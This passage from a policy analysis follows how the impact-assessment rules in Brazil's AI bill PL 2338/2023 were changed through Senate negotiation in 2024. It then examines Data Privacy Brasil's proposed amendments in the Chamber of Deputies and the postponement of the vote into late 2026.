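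For a hospital's diagnostic tool, ANPD would set general criteria for the impact assessment and decide how often the hospital or developer must update it. Anvisa would also regulate the criteria and frequency, in light of the technology and best practice in its sector. Anvisa could relax the assessment in some cases, subject to ANPD's general rules, while Article 26 lets ANPD, working with the rest of the SIA, decide when a simplified assessment is enough.

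There is a good case for involving Anvisa, which knows more than ANPD about how a missed tumour harms a patient. But Article 25 does not require ANPD to act first. Anvisa might issue detailed rules and then have to rewrite them when ANPD issues the general ones, and a hospital would have to follow both sets until the rewrite was done. The bill also defines the SIA as having no hierarchy among its members, which makes disagreements harder to settle.

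The June text established the SIA directly, but Article 45 of the bill now before Brazil's National Congress only authorises the executive to establish it. Because so much of the assessment procedure now depends on regulation, a delay in setting up the SIA would also delay those rules.

### Industry's objections and the workers' clause

In 2021 and 2022, much of the private sector argued for a law based on principles, without duties graded by risk. Data Privacy Brasil replied in Senate hearings that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for the most dangerous uses. By 2024 the bill's risk-based structure was fairly secure, and the dispute had moved to how heavy the duties should be. The federal audit court, which had reviewed the AI bills, warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

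Senators Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus proposed that only developers should have to assess a system, arguing that they understand their technology best, or that deployers should at least answer only for their own modifications. Gomes accepted part of this. He exempted distributors, who merely pass a system on, but kept the duty for deployers because they control how a system is used and may reconfigure it or add their own data. This seems right, since the developer of a hiring tool cannot know that one customer will use it to reject everyone with a gap in their employment history.

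The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) won its clearest concession on labour. A draft written after June gave workers a right to take part in impact assessments and included rules on mass layoffs. Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes removed both on 28 November in response to CNI's requests. The June text does not contain the participation right, so it must have been added and removed within about five months. Trade unions, including the federation of data-processing workers, had opposed CNI in the dispute.

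Zanatta and Rielli do not give CNI's reasons. In December, Senator Marcos Rogério tried to remove the remaining labour provisions, arguing that they would create excessive bureaucracy and hinder AI adoption. Gomes rejected his amendments. The approved text still requires the regulators to develop guidelines with the labour ministry on reducing job losses, improving workplace safety, supporting collective bargaining and training workers.

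Guidelines like these are a poor substitute for the lost right. A warehouse worker may know that a scheduling program leaves too little time between shifts, which its developer could easily miss. The removed clause would have let workers get that into the assessment before launch. Under Article 25, paragraph 8, regulators could still require employers to consult workers, but no one has to wait for that before using the software.

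The concession may have helped the bill pass. The São Paulo industry federation FIESP had sided with CNI on the labour rules, and on 5 December Gomes named FIESP among the bill's supporters, along with the banking federation Febraban and the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

### Data Privacy Brasil supports the result

In November, Data Privacy Brasil publicly expressed concern about efforts to dilute the bill. But after the unanimous committee vote, two of its directors, Zanatta and Rielli, wrote in the organisation's analysis that the text "remains protective of fundamental rights" and that they viewed the vote "very positively". They urged the Senate and then the Chamber to approve the bill without setbacks.

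They openly reported the loss of the labour provisions and of several rules on the integrity of information, but were less forthcoming about impact assessments. They noted that companies "may" carry out a preliminary assessment and described this as encouraging self-assessment, without mentioning that the assessment had been compulsory. They wrote that companies were free to create their own methods, subject to a minimum, but did not mention that the four stages had been removed. Their list of assessment rules omits the paragraph on public participation.

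This is partly because they compared the committee's December text with the November version, and by then most of the damage to the assessment articles had probably been done. A reader who wanted to know how the bill had changed since the Commission of Jurists' draft would have learned that its "core structure" survived, which is true of the risk categories but much less true of the assessment procedure.

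Data Privacy Brasil had sound tactical reasons for supporting the bill. Zanatta and Rielli feared further amendments that would weaken the high-risk rules or strip regulators of their power to intervene, and Marcos Rogério's proposals showed that some senators wanted to cut more. The approved text also met several of the organisation's older demands by making assessments compulsory for high-risk systems, requiring them before launch and making their conclusions public. The data protection law imposes none of these requirements on its own impact report (RIPD).

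This support is harder to reconcile with the organisation's insistence since 2020 that the statute set a minimum procedure. The approved Article 25 has much the same weakness as the RIPD rules, because it gives a short list of contents and leaves the procedure to a regulator. Data Privacy Brasil could reasonably prefer an imperfect law to none, but by its own argument this was a serious defect, and its December analysis did not say so. Nine months later, the organisation asked the Chamber to restore the four stages.

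## The attempt to amend the text in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

On 4 April 2025 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a special committee of 34 full members to examine the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025). Luísa Canziani became its chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025) scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, after which Ribeiro would write his report and the committee would vote.

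Data Privacy Brasil submitted its amendments in September 2025. It wrote them for the committee's parliamentary advisers, so the document mostly sets the Senate's wording beside the proposed wording, with a short justification. Chapter 4 covers impact assessments, but several of the most important changes to them are in other chapters, including those on rights and on public authorities.

### The preliminary assessment becomes compulsory again

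The main amendment to Article 12 changes "may" to "must", so every AI agent would have to classify a system's risk before selling or using it. The Senate's text lets sectoral authorities simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, but the amendment mentions only simplification and gives that decision to the competent authority, ANPD.

Data Privacy Brasil argues that a mandatory preliminary assessment would lighten the burden on companies, which would know whether they needed a full assessment and could plan their mitigation measures early. This is not very convincing, since a company that wants to know can already carry out a preliminary assessment voluntarily. The better argument for making it compulsory is that some companies would rather not know whether they need a full assessment. The organisation also points out that ANPD recommends writing a data protection impact report (RIPD) before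 processing begins. That supports doing the assessment early, but a recommendation is weak support for making it compulsory.

The amendment does not restore the requirement in the Senate's June 2024 draft to keep the preliminary assessment for five years. A sectoral authority could ask to see the assessment, but Article 12 would not expressly forbid a company from deleting it.

### The four stages return, with a gap

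A new Article 25-B would put the assessment method back into the statute. It has the 2023 bill's four stages and nearly the same list of things to record. Data Privacy Brasil gives three reasons for it:

- Authorities use the assessment to check whether a company has complied with the law, so waiting for each sector's regulator to define the method would delay enforcement.
- Some regulators would act sooner than others, and companies in different sectors would face unequal treatment in the meantime.
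- Without a minimum method, even companies acting in good faith would produce inconsistent assessments, and an authority might penalise them for choosing the wrong approach.

The argument about delay is somewhat overstated, because the Senate's text already contains a duty to assess and a short list of contents, and neither depends entirely on sectoral rules. But the concern is fair, since an authority would struggle to fault a thin assessment under that list. The argument about penalties is probably the most useful in the Chamber, because it gives companies their own reason to want more detail in the law.

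The justification also states that the first version of the bill had no adequate method. This is wrong if it refers to the May 2023 text, which contained these same four stages, but the organisation probably meant the Senate's version. Either way, it could have strengthened its case by telling deputies that the Commission of Jurists wrote the stages and that the Senate's rapporteur still had them in his draft of June 2024.

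The list in Article 25-B also skips from item (c) to item (e). In the 2023 bill, item (d) covered the severity of harm, including the effort needed to mitigate it. The amendment moves the part about effort into the item on likelihood and drops severity, apparently by accident. If Congress enacted the amendment as written, a company would have to estimate how many benefit claimants its system might wrongly reject, but the list would not expressly require it to consider how badly a rejection would hurt them.

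Article 25-B also omits some of the organisation's earlier demands. It does not list work and the environment among the matters to assess, and it does not restore the precautionary rule on irreversible harm. It does bring back the 2023 bill's broad reference to the "benefits associated with" a system. Article 25 keeps the Senate's narrower phrase, benefits to fundamental rights, so the law would contain both.

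### A simplified procedure for unspecified systems

Article 25-C sets out a simplified procedure, also in four steps. It covers risks, benefits, the system's logic, the likelihood of harm and the number of people affected, but omits test results, staff training and measures to inform the public.

The article does not specify who may use this procedure. Read literally, it applies to every impact assessment, because it provides that the assessment of AI systems "will follow" a simplified procedure, which would contradict Article 25-B. The procedure is probably meant for the cases ANPD defines under Article 26, which already lets the authority simplify assessments according to the type of company. A cross-reference to Article 26 would solve the problem. Without one, a large company could argue that it only has to follow the shorter list.

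### General rules before sectoral rules

Data Privacy Brasil also objects to giving ANPD and the sectoral authorities overlapping powers to regulate assessments. It argues that the overlap creates legal uncertainty and conflicts with Article 46 of the same bill, which gives ANPD the job of issuing binding general rules on the procedure.

The amendments to Articles 25 and 26 would require ANPD to set the general criteria "as a priority" and would let sectoral authorities regulate specific aspects only afterwards. The amendments also appear to remove these authorities' power to relax the assessment in particular cases.

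This would prevent conflicting rules, but it could also cause delays, because "as a priority" sets no deadline. Another amendment in the submission, to Article 49, would require ANPD to hold a public consultation and hearings and analyse the likely effects before issuing any rule. These requirements are sensible but take time, and a health regulator with good rules ready could not issue them until ANPD finished.

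The sequence is much easier to defend if Article 25-B also passes, since companies would have a usable method in the statute while they waited. If deputies accepted the sequence but rejected Article 25-B, the result might be worse than the Senate's text, because the statute would set only a weak minimum and every sectoral regulator would be waiting for ANPD.

### Participation as the rule

A new paragraph in Article 25 would make public participation in the impact assessment compulsory. ANPD, in cooperation with the sectoral authorities, could simplify or waive this requirement, but only under criteria it had already set. This would reverse the Senate's default, so companies would have to consult the public if regulators did nothing.

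The chapter on fundamental rights goes further and proposes adding a right to participate to Article 6, which lists the rights of people affected by high-risk systems. Civil society organisations could exercise the right on people's behalf, and companies would have to invite vulnerable groups to take part. The submission also defines "vulnerable group", which partly answers the organisation's old complaint that the bill did not specify who should take part. The submission cites a 2025 study by the law scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who argue that people affected by AI should have their own participation rights and not merely be consulted as stakeholders.

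Article 6 would create a right to participate, with no exceptions, while Article 25 would let ANPD waive participation, and the amendments do not specify which prevails. The right also covers preliminary assessments, but only people affected by high-risk systems would have it. A company often cannot know whether its system is high-risk until it has finished the preliminary assessment, when it is too late to invite anyone to take part. Limiting the right to the full assessment would avoid this problem.

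### Publication and policing

Chapter 4 does not amend the rule on publication, but the chapter on public authorities does, for private companies as well. Article 28 of the Senate's text makes the conclusions of the assessment public. Data Privacy Brasil's amendment would make the assessment itself public, still subject to trade secret protection. The company would have to publish it through an accessible channel, in clear and current language that people with disabilities can also use.

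This goes beyond the organisation's 2023 report, in which it accepted publication of the conclusions alone. The justification also calls for a contact channel for people to comment on or oppose a system, but the proposed article does not create one.

The submission's strictest requirements concern policing. Before using an AI system for public security, an agency would need an independent technical opinion on the risk of discrimination, written by an accredited academic body, civil society organisation or expert. This is a stronger check than a self-assessment. The agency would also have to list the system in a national public register, along with any impact assessments and a history of incidents. Data Privacy Brasil has a modest interest in the proposal because it might qualify to write the required opinions, as it offers consultancy and carries out what it calls civic audits.

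For other sectors, an amendment to Article 48 would let the sectoral authority decide when outsiders must conduct or audit an assessment. The 2023 bill gave a similar power to its single authority.

### An invented example: buying a CV-screening tool

The table compares what the two texts would require in a hypothetical case. A supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and its recruiters interview only those near the top. The software company trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and the tool tends to give low scores to people who live far from the store. The law is in force, but ANPD has not yet issued its rules on assessments.

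| | Senate text | With the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, before selling the tool | Full assessment with a short list of contents; preliminary assessment optional | Preliminary assessment, then a full one in four stages, including test results and the number of people affected |
| Supermarket chain, before using the tool | Preliminary assessment optional; duty to do a full one open to dispute | Preliminary assessment compulsory; duty to do a full one still open to dispute |
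| Whom they must consult | Nobody, unless regulators require it | Affected people, including vulnerable groups, as part of any full assessment |
| What the public sees | The conclusions, without trade secrets | The whole assessment, without trade secrets |

Under the Senate's text, the software company could record a moderate risk of bias and note that recruiters make the final decision. The amendments would require the company to record its tests, with special attention to discrimination. A trade union taking part might point out that long commutes are common among poorer applicants. The company could then remove applicants' addresses from the data and test the tool again.

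But the software company would hold this consultation before its first sale, when it might not know who would buy the tool or where the shops were. The supermarket chain knows both, but its own duty remains uncertain because the amendments keep the Senate's wording in Article 25, which refers to whoever "introduces or places" a system on the market. For a tool like this, adding "or uses" to that sentence might help applicants as much as restoring the four stages.

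### Cost, trade secrets and sectoral expertise

During the Senate debate, Senator Marcos Rogério and others warned that heavy duties would create bureaucracy and slow the adoption of AI. Data Privacy Brasil replies that a clear procedure makes compliance easier, and that ANPD could simplify the assessment and the consultation where appropriate. The claim about easier compliance is plausible for the method, because a company with a fixed list of contents needs less legal advice about what to write. It is less plausible for participation, because finding affected people, giving them documents they can understand and recording their comments all cost money. The submission includes no estimate of that cost.

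Timing makes this worse for small companies. ANPD could grant exemptions only after establishing criteria for them. Until then, a start-up with three employees would have the same duty to consult as a bank, and the amendment does not define a lighter form of consultation. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 had avoided this problem by exempting smaller firms in the text itself. The campaign would give up little by supporting a similar clause, although the exemption should probably depend on how many people a system affects as well as on the company's size, because a very small company can sell a hiring tool to hundreds of employers.

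The amendments keep the existing protection for trade secrets. But publishing the whole assessment would give companies more to withhold, and a developer might claim that its test results reveal how its model works. The proposed Article 28 leaves the details to regulation and does not require a company to justify what it removes.

The same submission is much stricter about secrecy in its proposals on data centres. Anyone refusing to release environmental information would have to give reasons and explain how to appeal, and companies could not use trade secrecy to hide their energy and water use. An absolute ban on trade secrecy claims would go too far for impact assessments, which may contain real secrets. But the duty to give reasons and allow an appeal would suit them well, and it is odd that the organisation did not propose it for them.

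The objection about expertise is that ANPD knows less about medicine than the health regulator Anvisa, and less about telecommunications than the regulator Anatel. Data Privacy Brasil accepts this, and its amendments let sectoral authorities write specific rules after ANPD's general ones, and receive and analyse the assessments in their sectors. This division seems reasonable for the assessment procedure, because a good assessment has similar stages in a hospital and a bank.

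The submission would let ANPD review a sectoral authority's decision on whether a system is high-risk, which is harder to defend where that decision depends on knowledge of the sector. But the submission also keeps the Senate's wording that gives sectoral authorities the prevailing role on technical matters in their markets. If Anvisa decided that a diagnostic tool was not high-risk and ANPD disagreed, both could cite the law in their favour.

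### The Chamber postpones the vote

The committee continued gathering views after its hearings were due to end. It held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025, and *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, summarised the seminar for the committee's members.

A vote seemed possible in June 2026, when Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI among the main items for the week in Congress. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that he did so because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's voting agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate.

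The talks with the Senate matter for Data Privacy Brasil's amendments because if the Chamber changes the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes. Deputies who restored the four stages or compulsory participation would be asking the Senate to accept provisions it removed in 2024. Motta wants an agreement beforehand, which gives Ribeiro a reason to avoid amendments that senators would reject, but might also give the organisation a second chance to persuade senators.

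In June, Ribeiro ruled out putting incentives for data centre investment in the AI bill and asked Congress to give priority to a separate project that offers them, according to *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026).

Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI. The bill provides for transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data, and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Audits could uncover some of the same problems as impact assessments, but they would be a poor substitute if they took place only after a system was in use. The bill also may not cover job applicants, who are not obviously consumers of the tools that reject them.

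By mid-July Congress had put off the vote on PL 2338/2023 until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A newer bill on the governance of AI in the public sector, PL 846/2026, was also pending in Congress.

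As of early December 2026, the Chamber appears not to have voted and Ribeiro appears not to have published a report, so it is unclear which of the assessment amendments he would accept. Voters chose two of each state's three senators in October. If the bill returns to the Senate after the new members take office in February 2027, many of the senators deciding on the Chamber's amendments will not have voted on the 2024 text.
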